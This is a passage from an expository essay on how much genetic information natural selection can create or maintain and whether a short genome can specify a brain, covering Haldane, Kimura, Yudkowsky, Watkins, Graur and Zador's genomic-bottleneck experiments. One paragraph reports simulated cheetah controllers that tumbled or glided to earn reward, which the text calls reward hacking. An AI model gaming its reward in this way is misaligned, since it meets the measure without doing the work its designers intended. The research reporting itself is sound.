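Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, model a population that starts with a random genome and accepts beneficial mutations one at a time until no single change of a letter can improve it. If sites don't interact, selection has to correct about 75% of the letters, because a random letter has a one in four chance of being right. If every site affects the benefit of changes at every other site, a population with a genome of five million letters stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations. Any further single change would then do harm, so selection preserves every letter, although nearly all of them are still random. Counting two bits for each preserved letter would give ten million bits, but selection did not supply most of them.

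Real genomes lie between the two extremes. Many variants that affect height or the risk of common diseases have small effects that add up roughly independently, so MacKay's model is a reasonable approximation for them. A new organ or a new kind of reward circuit may need changes that help only in combination, and in those cases Worden's pessimism is more justified.

### A general bound

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that covers both sexual and asexual populations. The gain in genetic information in one generation is at most

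k × N × C

In this formula N is the size of the population. k is 1 if selection influences the choice of one parent for each offspring, as in asexual species, and 2 if it influences the choice of both. C is the cost of selection, the variation in reproductive success between different genotypes. It is

C = Σ x log₂ w × w

where the sum runs over all the genotypes in the population, x is the share of individuals with a given genotype, and w is their average number of offspring divided by the average for the population. The bound uses the expected value of C, averaged over the states the population might be in. If half the population has genes that give them 20% more surviving children than average, and the other half 20% fewer, C is 0.5 × 1.2 × log₂(1.2) + 0.5 × 0.8 × log₂(0.8), or about 0.03. If everyone has the same expected number of children, C is zero, however many of them die in accidents.

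The proof treats producing the next generation as drawing kN parents from the population. Without selection, every individual would be equally likely to be drawn, but selection makes the fitter ones more likely. C measures how far selection shifts the probabilities in a single draw, using the same formula that defines genetic information. Over kN draws, these shifts add up to kNC bits. The information in the resulting population can't exceed this total, so one generation can add at most kNC bits.

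The early limits in effect allowed the whole population only C bits, the tilt of one draw. For example, Kimura's load of 0.199 allows C to be as high as 0.29, which is exactly his rate. The new bound is about N times higher because a variant's fate depends on thousands of draws, and a tiny tilt to each can substantially change an outcome that chance would otherwise decide. The early calculations ignored chance and assumed that selection alone determines the outcome.

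Suppose a population has 10,000 individuals with one copy of each gene, half of them carry a variant, and selection is so strong that only carriers reproduce. The variant takes over in one generation. Without selection, it would have had a 50% chance of taking over, so selection has added one bit. C is also one, because half the population has twice the average number of offspring and the other half has none.

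If the variant instead raises fitness by only 0.004%, its chance of eventually taking over rises from 50% to about 60%, which is worth 0.028 bits. The total selection required over many thousands of generations is about 0.000003. Thirty-six such variants add up to one bit and require about a ten-thousandth as much selection as the strongly selected variant did. Most of strong selection is wasted on making a variant spread quickly, because the speed of its rise leaves no trace in the DNA once everyone carries it.

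Only weak selection at a very large number of sites can therefore approach the bound. Even then, it falls short if selection changes direction and undoes earlier changes, or if some of the population's limited capacity for selection goes to removing harmful mutations. A high bound also does not mean that a population has enough useful variants for selection to act on.

In *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* (1995), Kimura later found a limit that grows with population size. Under this limit, the number of sites at which favourable mutations can spread at the same time is less than 5% of the effective population size, if a tenth of a species' reproductive capacity is available for the purpose. For an effective size of 10,000, the limit is about 500 sites.

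### How much the human line could have gained

The human and chimpanzee lines split about six million years ago, or roughly 250,000 generations at 25 years each. At Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation, natural selection would have added about 72,500 bits in that time, or 9 KB, which is a few pages of plain text.

Hledík and colleagues illustrate their bound with an effective population size of 10,000, k = 2 and a cost of 0.03, which they call meagre. The bound is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over 250,000 generations, that comes to 150 million bits (about 19 MB), or about 2.5% of the genome's storage capacity.

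| Rate | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane: one substitution per 300 generations, at two bits each | 0.007 | 0.2 KB |
| Kimura | 0.29 | 9 KB |
| Worden, with four offspring per pair | 1 | 31 KB |
| Hledík and colleagues, illustration | 600 | 19 MB |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 600, and the top and bottom rows by a factor of almost 100,000. Hledík and colleagues calculate that selection at their illustrative rate could fill 10% of the human genome's capacity in about a million generations, but they add that this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient at adding information, and changes in its direction could have reversed earlier adaptation.

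The number of DNA letters that have changed supports the same conclusion. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by a single letter at roughly 35 million places, and about half of those changes occurred on the human line. Even if selection had driven all of them, 17.5 million letters at two bits each would hold only 4.4 MB. Selection could also have begun to favour letters that were already present by chance. A random letter is right one time in four, so this might add another third, for a total of about 6 MB. This estimate isn't a strict ceiling, because it leaves out inserted and duplicated DNA and sites where people still differ. But 19 MB of newly specified sequence seems to be more than selection could have added.

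The true figure is probably far below 6 MB as well, because most of the changes appear to have spread by chance. Kimura proposed this in his neutral theory of 1968 to explain why DNA changes so much faster than Haldane's limit allows. Substitutions that spread by chance involve no selective deaths, so Haldane's limit does not restrict their number, and they add no genetic information.

Haldane's limit, at the other end of the table, looks too strict. It allows about 830 substitutions driven by selection since the split. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a typical human protein has changed by about one amino acid in that time. If selection drove even a tenth of those changes, that would be about 2,000 substitutions, more than twice the limit, without counting changes in the control sequences that make up most of the constrained genome.

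The range between these extremes is hard to narrow because comparisons between species usually miss the kind of selection that accumulates information most efficiently. Geneticists can detect this selection only by combining data from thousands of sites that affect the same trait, and they must already know which sites those are.

The difference between 9 KB and several megabytes matters most for traits found only in humans. If a tenth of all new information went into the brain, as Worden assumed for illustration, Kimura's rate would allow less than a kilobyte for everything that distinguishes the human brain from the brain of our common ancestor with chimpanzees, including whatever is new in language, planning and social life. The 6 MB estimate would allow up to about 600 KB.

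## How much information selection can maintain against mutation

A species that has stopped adapting still needs selection, because every generation copies its DNA with errors. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) puts the human mutation rate at 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per base pair per generation. A newborn has 6.4 billion base pairs, counting both copies of the genome, and so carries about 77 new mutations. If selection never removed the harmful ones, even traits as old as hunger would decay.

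### One mutation, one death

In 1937, twenty years before his paper on the cost of selection, Haldane calculated how much harmful mutations reduce a population's average reproduction when selection keeps them in check. Suppose people have one copy of each gene, and a mutation at some site reduces its carriers' expected number of children by a fraction s. In each generation, new mutations raise the share of carriers by the mutation rate, μ, and selection lowers it by s times the share. The two balance when the share is μ/s. The population's average loss is the share of carriers multiplied by the loss to each, or (μ/s) × s = μ.

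A mild harmful mutation eventually does about as much total harm as a severe one, because it spreads to more people. A fatal mutation ends with its first carrier, while one that reduces a carrier's number of children by 1% spreads to about a hundred people before it causes one failure to reproduce. Biologists call this "one mutation, one death".

Mutation load is the share of fitness that a population loses to harmful mutations. If L sites affect fitness and their effects multiply, average fitness is e^(−Lμ) times that of a mutation-free genome. If a species can survive losing half of its potential offspring this way, Lμ can be at most ln 2, or about 0.69, so the species can maintain about 0.69/μ sites. Higher fertility raises this limit only slowly. A species that could survive losing seven of every eight potential offspring could maintain three times as many sites.

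The German chemist Manfred Eigen reached a similar limit in 1971 for the molecules that copied themselves at the origin of life. A molecule of length L makes a perfect copy with a probability of about e^(−Lμ). If the molecule is too long, perfect copies become too rare to replace themselves, even if they reproduce faster than the mutants, and errors accumulate in the population. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster called this an "error catastrophe".

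In *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, Altenberg (2019) traces the catastrophe to an assumption about fitness. In Eigen's model one sequence is best and all others are equally bad, so selection can't favour a molecule with one error over a molecule with fifty. If each error instead lowers fitness by a further 10%, information declines gradually as the mutation rate rises, and there is no maximum length. For a genome of 10,000 two-state sites and a mutation rate of 1%, Altenberg's formulas imply that about 91% of sites stay in the better state, which preserves some 5,600 bits. The 1/μ rule would allow only 100 sites. But the model assumes an infinite population, whose average member leaves about 10⁻⁴⁰ times as many offspring as a perfect one would. Haldane's load therefore remains, and it is an open question whether it matters when no perfect individual exists.

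### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky used the load argument to estimate how much of the human genome selection can maintain. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* assumes his limit of one bit of selection per generation for mammals and a rate of 10⁻⁸ copying errors per base per generation. Under the rule of one mutation, one death, every functional base needs the same amount of selection to protect it, however important it is. One bit of selection could therefore protect about 10⁸ bases, or 25 MB at two bits per base.

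He concluded that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk is junk, and that animals probably reached their limit within 100 million generations of the first multicellular life. He thought that evolution had only exchanged old complexity for new since then.

The step from one bit to 10⁸ bases is loose, but Haldane's calculation gives nearly the same answer. One bit of selection means that half of the offspring fail to reproduce. Selection can then maintain 0.69/μ sites against mutation, or 69 million bases, which hold 17 MB.

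Measurements of the genome don't clearly refute Yudkowsky's limit. Rands and colleagues counted 253 million base pairs as constrained, two and a half times as many as he allowed. However, Galeota-Sprung and colleagues adopt an estimate that only 40% of mutations at functional sites are harmful, which would raise his limit to 250 million.

### Aaronson's objection

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that a genome can have many more functional bases than the number of choices selection has made. He imagined a programmer writing a program in which many bits appear at random and many others follow mechanically from earlier ones. The programmer can correct only K bits, but the finished program could still depend on nearly all its bits, because the corrected bits interact with the rest.

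Yudkowsky accepted this as a point about the speed of evolution. A cell can accidentally duplicate a whole gene, and a few changes to the spare copy may then produce a second useful protein, so selection has supplied far fewer bits than the new gene contains. But copying errors affect every base of the new gene at the usual rate, whatever its origin, and the cell has no mechanism for determining what a damaged base should have been. His limit of 10⁸ therefore applied to all bases whose alteration would lower fitness.

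Aaronson agreed that he had misread the argument, but found a different gap in it. If some genes could make up for errors in others, a genome might protect far more than 10⁸ bases. Error-correcting codes work in a similar way, storing a message with enough redundancy to repair mistakes. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a computer of any size can work reliably with unreliable parts, provided that errors are rare enough and the machine keeps correcting them. Aaronson thought this kind of error correction unlikely in real organisms, since a change to a single base can cause severe disease, and Yudkowsky agreed that such codes had never evolved.

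### The simulation that failed

Yudkowsky had also written a short program to check his limit. Each pair of parents had four children, whose genomes mixed their parents' genomes, and the fitter half of the children survived. With a mutation rate of 10% per site, the limit allowed ten good sites, but the simulated population kept about twenty.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program to run faster. He used a population of 1,000 with 1,000 sites each, let mutations turn good sites bad but never the reverse, and varied the mutation rate μ from 3% to 14%. The number of good sites was proportional to 1/μ² instead of 1/μ, so halving the mutation rate roughly quadrupled the number. Runs of 5,000 generations gave almost the same results as runs of 300. A population of 100 kept about a third fewer good sites but showed the same pattern. At a mutation rate of 0.5%, where Yudkowsky's rule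 allows 200 good sites, Dai's population kept 947 of its 1,000.

Another commenter removed sex from the program, and the old limit applied again. Asexual populations kept 6 bits at a mutation rate of 10%, 12 or 13 at 5% and 27 at 2.5%. Haldane's formula, 0.69/μ, gives 6.9, 13.9 and 27.7 bits.

Sex raises the mutation rate a population can tolerate for the same reason as in MacKay's model, except that selection now removes harmful mutations instead of adding good sites. If the average person carries 10,000 harmful mutations, the standard deviation is about 100. When the less healthy half fails to reproduce, the average falls by 80, so the population can tolerate 80 new harmful mutations per child, compared with about one under "one mutation, one death".

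The same reasoning explains why the mutation rate μ is squared in Dai's result. If a long genome has G good sites, mutation spoils μG of them per generation, and selection can restore about 0.8√G. The two rates balance when G is 0.64/μ².

According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky's argument has a faulty step. Even if every mutation leads to one death, each death may remove many mutations, because the individuals selected against tend to carry more mutations than average. His rule would hold if each mutation killed its carriers independently of the others, as a fatal mutation does.

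Yudkowsky conceded the point, writing "One death, many mutations", and added a warning to his post. He withdrew his calculation but still thought that species gain about one bit per generation. He also asked why a genome with three billion meaningful bases would contain fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes. The number of genes is weak evidence of how many bases are meaningful, though, because most of the constrained sequence in the human genome doesn't code for protein.

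### Breeding as a way of sending messages

Watkins's *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008) gave the simulation's result a mathematical basis. It imagines a geneticist, Alice, who is in prison and can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce in each generation and eventually releases them. Her colleague Bob then catches one fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. The longest message Alice can send reliably is the most information that selection can put into a genome and keep there. Bob is allowed only one fly because every member of a species has to carry the instructions for building itself.

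In Watkins's model, Alice has an ideal genome in mind and breeds from the half of the flies that match it best. Each site in an offspring comes from a randomly chosen parent, and mutation then flips it with probability μ. If the genome is short enough that most offspring have no mutations, Alice can keep all the flies identical, and her message can be up to 0.69/μ bits long, which is Eigen's limit.

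Alice can send much more information with a long genome that she controls only loosely. With a mutation rate μ of 0.1%, a short genome holds at most 693 bits. In a large population with a million sites per genome, Watkins's equations predict that each site is in the state Alice wants about 69% of the time. Each site then carries only about a tenth of a bit, but the whole genome holds around 100,000 bits. The limit for very long genomes is about 0.11/μ². Watkins describes such genomes as error-correcting codes "in a sense", since the message survives although many individual sites are wrong. Aaronson had raised and set aside a similar possibility a year earlier.

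Asexual flies do far worse. Their limit grows in proportion to ln N/μ, so even an enormous population adds little.

Watkins's analysis explains Dai's result, although Dai counted good sites and Watkins counted information. A site that is good half the time holds no information. In both models, a loss proportional to the mutation rate balances a gain proportional to a square root, which produces the 1/μ². For Dai's 1,000 sites at a mutation rate of 0.5%, this balance predicts 962 good sites, and he found 947. The prediction is less accurate at high mutation rates. At 10%, it is 64 good sites in a very long genome, whereas Yudkowsky's program kept about 20. Selection has less variation to work with in a small population with only two parents per child.

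The square law does not carry over to humans. Watkins found that it needs a population larger than about 1/(4μ), where μ is the mutation rate. Dai simulated 1,000 individuals, more than the 50 needed at his lowest mutation rate. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, the law needs 25 million, but the effective size of the human population was closer to 10,000 over most of its history.

### Strong and weak selection

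Hledík and colleagues extended Watkins's result to populations of realistic size. They asked how many bits a population can maintain for each unit of C, their measure of the cost of selection. Selection is severe when C is one unit per generation, as when only half of the population reproduces.

Suppose first that selection removes every harmful mutation in the generation in which it arises. A site with two possible versions then holds one bit. The population receives Nμ new mutations at that site per generation, and removing each of them costs 1/(N ln 2). The population size cancels, and one unit of cost maintains

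ln 2 / μ

bits. This is Haldane's limit again.

Now suppose that selection is so weak that drift mostly decides which version of a site prevails. Most of the time everyone has the same version, so people don't differ at that site and it costs nothing. When versions do compete, selection makes the better one slightly more likely to win. If it raises fitness by a fraction s, the site holds about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits and costs about Nμs²/(2 ln 2) per generation. The strength of selection cancels when one is divided by the other, which leaves N/μ bits per unit of cost. With a correction for larger populations, the formula is

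N / [μ(1 + 4Nμ)]

In a very large population this becomes 1/(4μ²), which is Watkins's square law.

With N = 10⁴ and μ = 10⁻⁸, one unit of cost maintains about 7 × 10⁷ bits (about 9 MB) under the strongest selection and 10¹² bits under weak selection. The weak-selection figure is more than 160 times the 6 × 10⁹ bits that the genome can store, so storage capacity would limit a genome under weak selection long before selection did. Even at a cost of 0.03, the weak-selection formula allows five times the storage capacity.

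In the simulation with 1,000 weakly selected sites, a population of 40 maintained 88 bits using 0.0012 units per generation. That is about 71,000 bits per unit, close to the 74,000 that the formula predicts. With the same 0.0012 units and the same mutation rate, the strongest selection would have maintained fewer than two bits.

The formula assumes that sites don't interfere with one another. Hledík and colleagues tested this with 10,000 sites. With free recombination, the sites behaved almost independently as long as the total cost of selection stayed below about 0.1. Above that, the population increasingly lost good versions of some sites because they happened to occur alongside bad versions of others, and extremely strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at every level of cost. Real chromosomes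 lie in between, because neighbouring sites usually pass to children together. Some sites also matter only in combination, and selection on parts of the genome is certainly strong. No one has proved a general limit on how much information selection can maintain, comparable to the limit on how fast it can add information.

### Does mutation limit the functional fraction?

Dan Graur, a biologist at the University of Houston, used mutation load to argue against ENCODE's claim that 80% of the genome is functional. A population of constant size must make up for harmful mutations with extra births, and the number needed depends on how many sites are functional and how often mutation damages them (Graur 2017, *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*). He estimated that over the past 200,000 years, each couple needed between 2.1 and 3.0 children to keep the population constant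 (University of Houston, *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*). If 80% of the genome were functional, each couple would need 15 on average, and all but two would have to die or fail to reproduce. Graur set an upper limit of 25% on the functional fraction and thought 10% to 15% more likely.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues repeated the calculation with a harmful mutation rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per functional site. If adults can have at most 1.8 times the number of children needed for replacement, Graur's method then allows only about 2% of the genome to be functional, or up to 10% on a looser reading. Graur's higher figure of 25% presumably depends on a lower mutation rate.

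They nevertheless reject the method because it compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations. Suppose that 5% of the genome is functional and that a harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1% in people with two copies and by 0.5% in people with one. The average person then carries about 320 such mutations. Someone with none would have 4.95 times the average fitness, but the probability of carrying none is e⁻³²⁰, so such a person will never exist.

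They therefore asked how fit the fittest real person would be. The number of mutations per person has a standard deviation of about 18, so the luckiest person in a billion, about five standard deviations below the average, has some 230 mutations instead of 320. Each mutation reduces fitness by 0.5%, so having 90 fewer gives that person 1.56 times the average fitness. In general, the fittest person's fitness relative to the average is e^(5√(nus)), where n is the number of functional sites, u the harmful mutation rate per site and s the harm done by two copies of a mutation.

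| Functional fraction | Fittest of a billion, s = 0.1% | Fittest of a billion, s = 1% | Person with no harmful mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15 | 1.56 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.88 | 24 |
| 25% | 1.37 | 2.72 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 1.88 | 7.39 | 8 × 10¹³ |

Fitness is measured relative to the average person. A couple in which both partners had 2.72 times the average fitness would expect five or six surviving children, which is not unusual. Maintaining the genome against mutation looks difficult only if a large fraction of it is functional and mutations are fairly harmful. Assuming a population of a billion is also cautious, because humans were far fewer for most of their history and the fittest people in a smaller population would be less extreme. The authors take no position on the true functional fraction. They think it may well be low, but hold that mutation load does not show that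 it is.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues set average fitness to one in their calculation, which treats a mutation's harm as a disadvantage relative to other people. That is reasonable where people compete for a limited number of places, because someone loses out however healthy everyone is. It fits less well where a mutation would stop an embryo from developing in any population. Extra births have to replace those losses, as Graur says, so mutational load does limit the number of sites where a mutation is fatal. But mutations at most sites are not fatal. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues cite one estimate that about a third of the mutations that change a protein reduce fitness by less than 0.01%.

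Their figures can be combined with the cost formula of Hledík and colleagues. The variation in fitness due to harmful mutations is nus. If 8.2% of the genome is functional and s is 1%, this variation is about 0.013 and the cost is roughly 0.01 units per generation. Selection would then maintain up to 5 × 10¹⁰ bits per unit of cost, which is between the two extremes. If the whole genome were functional, the cost would be about 0.12 units. Neither cost is clearly more than humans could sustain.

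Mutation load therefore gives little support to premise 2. Showing that selection has specified only a small part of the genome requires comparisons between species. These suggest that the constrained part is at most 60 to 80 MB, but they leave out weakly selected sites.

For hunger, the difference between strong and weak selection may matter more than the total information selection can maintain. Some of the DNA behind hunger must be nearly exact, because one wrong letter can disable a protein, and those sites need the most selection to maintain. How strongly an infant reacts to an empty stomach could depend on thousands of sites with tiny effects, as height does, and maintaining these could take very little selection. Watkins suggested that complex organisms might develop robustly enough to use information spread so thinly, but he didn't know whether genomes tend to evolve that way.

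## How much of a brain a short genome can specify

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons (nerve cells), each connected to more than a thousand others. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) estimated how many bits it would take to list those connections one by one. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. The genome can store about six billion bits, roughly 600,000 times too few, even if the rest of the body needed none of them. Zador named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, give a lower figure of 10¹⁵ bits for the cortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer.

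Very small animals don't have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A table showing which neurons connect to which would take 302², or about 91,000, bits. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs and can hold 200 million bits, so the table would fill less than a two-thousandth of it. The human genome is only about 30 times as long, but the human brain has some 300 million times as many neurons.

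The figure of 10¹⁵ bits is for specifying every connection exactly, which a working brain doesn't require. People's brains differ in countless individual connections and still work. If one wiring in every 2ᵏ would work, specifying a working brain takes only k bits. Nobody knows k for a human brain. The genome is too small to hold a complete list of connections, but without knowing k we can't say whether it is large enough to specify a working brain.

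Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate rather than learned, and that the genome stores it in compressed form. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups reared by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers blocked all nerve activity in fish while their brains developed. When the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw, though they had had no chance to practise.

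Selection favours such head starts because young animals that function well are more likely to survive. Zador treats people as a partial exception because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. He expects innate and learned abilities to work together. For example, monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces the first time they see them, but they have to learn whose face is whose.

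### Rules in place of lists

Short wiring rules can produce more than the simple grid described earlier. Neurons carry marker molecules on their surfaces, which a growing nerve fibre can use to find its destination. The rule "connect only to neighbours with a different marker" is hardly longer than the rule for a grid but produces a more complicated network. Development can also reuse a design. Many brain regions contain repeated columns of cells, and neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

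Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron and the genome specifies only which types connect to which. That takes a table of a million yes-or-no entries, or 125 KB. Using a byte per entry to record the typical strength of each connection would raise the total to 1 MB, less than a sixtieth of the 61 MB that the constrained part of the human genome could hold. The table doesn't specify which individual neurons connect, so it would describe a huge number of slightly different brains.

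Rules of this kind account well for repeated structures, such as the circuits that detect edges in the visual cortex. Shuvaev and colleagues pointed out that repeated structures cannot by themselves contain specialised knowledge, such as a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of foxes. They asked whether a short description could produce a network that performs a particular task without training.

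### A small network that builds a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues experimented with artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training a network means adjusting its weights until it does a task well. The researchers paired a large network, which stood for a brain and did the task, with a much smaller one, which stood for a genome and generated the large network's weights.

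For handwritten digits, the large network had 784 input units, one for each pixel of an image, 800 units in the middle and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Every unit had a ten-bit label. An input unit's label gave the row and column of its pixel, and the middle units were numbered from 1 to 800. The small network received the labels of two units and returned the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produced all the weights of the large network. The labels correspond loosely to surface markers on real neurons.

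Training alternated between the two networks:

1. The large network practised the task for a short time, on 10,000 images.
2. The small network learned to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could.
3. The small network's output replaced the large network's weights.

Shuvaev and colleagues repeated this cycle 500 times. The small network had 1,973 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and the large one had 636,010, so the small network could not store each weight separately. It could reproduce only regular patterns, and each cycle pushed the large network towards weights with such patterns. The researchers then tested the large network on new images, using the generated weights without further training.

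| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after full training without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes, cats and cars. Both tasks have ten possible answers, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

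The digit network's high initial accuracy depended on how its strong and weak connections were arranged. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights that the small network had generated, keeping the same values but changing their positions, accuracy fell to 10%. The shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, so the overall mix of strengths was useful for learning.

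The evidence on whether compression extracts general knowledge is mixed. A network built to recognise digits learned to recognise pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspected that the digits were too simple to teach it anything general about images. The network built for CIFAR-10 did better when they retrained it on photographs of house numbers. It learned as quickly as a network that started with a full copy of the trained CIFAR-10 weights, although the compressed version had 92 times fewer parameters. When they carried over only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the images, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Carrying over only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Early layers seem to detect features that many kinds of image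 share, while later layers are more specific to the original task.

Compression also worked for video games. In BeamRider, a shooting game, a network with 3.3 million weights kept almost all of its ability when compressed about 3,500-fold, to fewer than a thousand parameters. This result is modest, though, because full training only doubled the score of an untrained network. Results for Space Invaders were similar.

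Shuvaev and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated cheetah, with a reward for running forward and a penalty for using force. Uncompressed networks often learned to tumble along on their heads or glide on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The compressed networks ran conventionally from the first attempt. When gravity was increased by 50%, they ran badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, much faster than copies of the uncompressed networks. Shuvaev and colleagues think that a small network can't easily encode odd, finicky solutions, so compression favours simple ones that work in more conditions.

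The cheetah result is only suggestive. The network had just 6,092 weights, the compression was 4.9-fold, and the learning curves came from four training runs. Compression also changed only the behaviour that earned the reward, not the reward itself.

### What the experiment leaves out

Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent rather than simulating evolution. Gradient descent calculates how to change every weight to reduce the error, whereas mutations happen without regard to whether they help. The small network also learned from weights that the large one had acquired through practice, as if parents passed on what they had learned. The researchers acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic and compare it to the Baldwin effect, in which animals that learn a useful behaviour quickly leave more offspring, and selection gradually makes the behaviour innate. Their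 results show that compact descriptions of these networks exist and that a powerful search can find them, but not whether mutation and selection could find comparable ones.

The experiments compressed networks between 5-fold and about 3,500-fold, but fitting a list of the human cortex's connections into the genome would need at least 100,000-fold compression. Part of the compression was easy, since other methods can remove 90% of a typical network's weights with little loss of accuracy. The small network also did not have to describe the CIFAR-10 network's architecture, which researchers had designed for images.

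Labelling N neurons uniquely takes log₂ N binary digits, so 10 digits are enough for about a thousand neurons and 37 for 10¹¹. The smallest possible generating network therefore grows very slowly as the network it builds gets bigger, which favours larger brains. By contrast, Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that even an efficient list of the cortex's connections would take about 260 terabytes. Nobody has shown that a generating network close to the minimum size could build anything as capable as a cortex.

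### Random wiring and other follow-ups

The 2024 method always builds the same large network from the same small one, but real development involves chance, and even animals with identical genomes end up with different wiring. Lachi and colleagues, who again included Zador, modelled this by sorting neurons into types. Their artificial genome stored an average connection strength and a spread for each pair of types, and each connection was drawn at random using those two numbers. With 16 types on each side of a layer, the genome stores 512 numbers for that layer, however many neurons it contains.

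This random method did worse than the 2024 method when there was little compression and better when there was a lot, for both digits and photographs. Lachi and colleagues infer that randomness may matter most in animals with large brains. The method was less successful at controlling simulated bodies. Even without compression, the randomly wired networks earned only about 75% of an ordinary network's reward with a four-legged "ant" and about 45% with the cheetah. Their performance declined slowly as the number of types fell, then dropped sharply at around 16.

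Lachi and colleagues also built 100 networks from one genome and tested each in the ant's normal body and in a body with longer legs. The networks varied widely in how well they controlled each body. This variation makes it more likely that some offspring will cope in a changing environment, although they can't pass on the wiring that happened to help them.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied the bottleneck to networks whose connections form loops, which lets them retain earlier inputs. One task was to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and the other was to compare a stimulus with an earlier stimulus. Networks built by a small generator did as well as those trained directly, and their wiring was much simpler. This is evidence that a trained network's wiring can be far more complicated than its task requires. But these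 tasks were small and artificial, and the human brain's wiring may be much closer to the minimum its tasks require.

*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that brains that develop from a relatively short genome contain reusable modules instead of hard-wired circuits for single tasks, and that species with more neurons for the size of their genomes depend more on experience. Genome length may be a poor measure for testing these predictions, because a long genome need not contain more genetic information than a short one. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as the human one.

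### What n bits can pick out

In all these models, a decoder takes a genome and returns an adult. There are 2ⁿ possible genomes of n bits, so a fixed decoder can return at most 2ⁿ different adults. Elaborate development doesn't raise that limit, because each genome still leads to one adult.

The limit does not restrict how intricate each outcome can be. A decoder that already contains complete plans for a cat and a dog needs only one bit to select which to build, although either animal has billions of neurons. In this case nearly all the information is in the decoder, so we can infer little from a genome's length unless we also know what the decoder supplies.

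For a person, the decoder includes a living egg cell, a womb and a normal childhood. The cell's machinery adds little separate information, because the genome encodes the proteins that read it. But development starts from a working cell, and lizard DNA in a human egg would almost certainly not produce a lizard. Comparing species avoids part of this difficulty. Mice and people both begin as fertilised mammalian eggs and use the same genetic code, so most of the innate difference between their brains must come from their DNA.

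### Does development add information?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed record of ancestors' experience that development unpacks into the brain's initial wiring. Some people object to counting the genome's bits at all, because they think DNA is more like a seed than a description. The video game Minecraft is a good test of this idea, because it seems to turn eight bytes into an enormous amount of detail. It builds each world from a 64-bit number called a seed, and a world is 60 million blocks long and 60 million wide, with mountains, rivers and caves that no designer placed individually.

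Suppose a player wants a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular spot, and a random world has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of containing it. There are only 2⁶⁴ seeds, so the chance that any of them produces the arrangement is about 2⁻³⁶, or one in 69 billion. If a random world instead has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of containing the arrangement, specifying it takes only 20 bits, and the player will find it after trying about a million seeds. Some 18 trillion seeds produce it, and choosing among those leaves 44 bits for other requests. Generating the world creates plenty of detail, but each request still uses up some of the seed's 64 bits.

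If a brain has 1,000 groups of cells, choosing one group as the source of a connection and another as its target takes about 20 bits. Ten thousand such choices would take 25 KB. The actual amount of information could be higher or lower, because some connections may form easily by default while others require several genes to work together. A 750 MB genome can easily hold instructions for this kind of wiring, but it can't specify 10¹⁴ independent choices.

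However, a useful ability doesn't always take many bits of genetic information to specify, even if it is sophisticated. Zador gives the example of a one-sentence rule for wiring a brain: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind did something close to this with AlphaZero, which became a superhuman player by playing against itself. A fairly short program and a great deal of computation produced the millions of weights in its network. The arrangement in Minecraft takes many bits to specify because it is arbitrary, whereas "the best way to play Go" is a short description of something very complicated.

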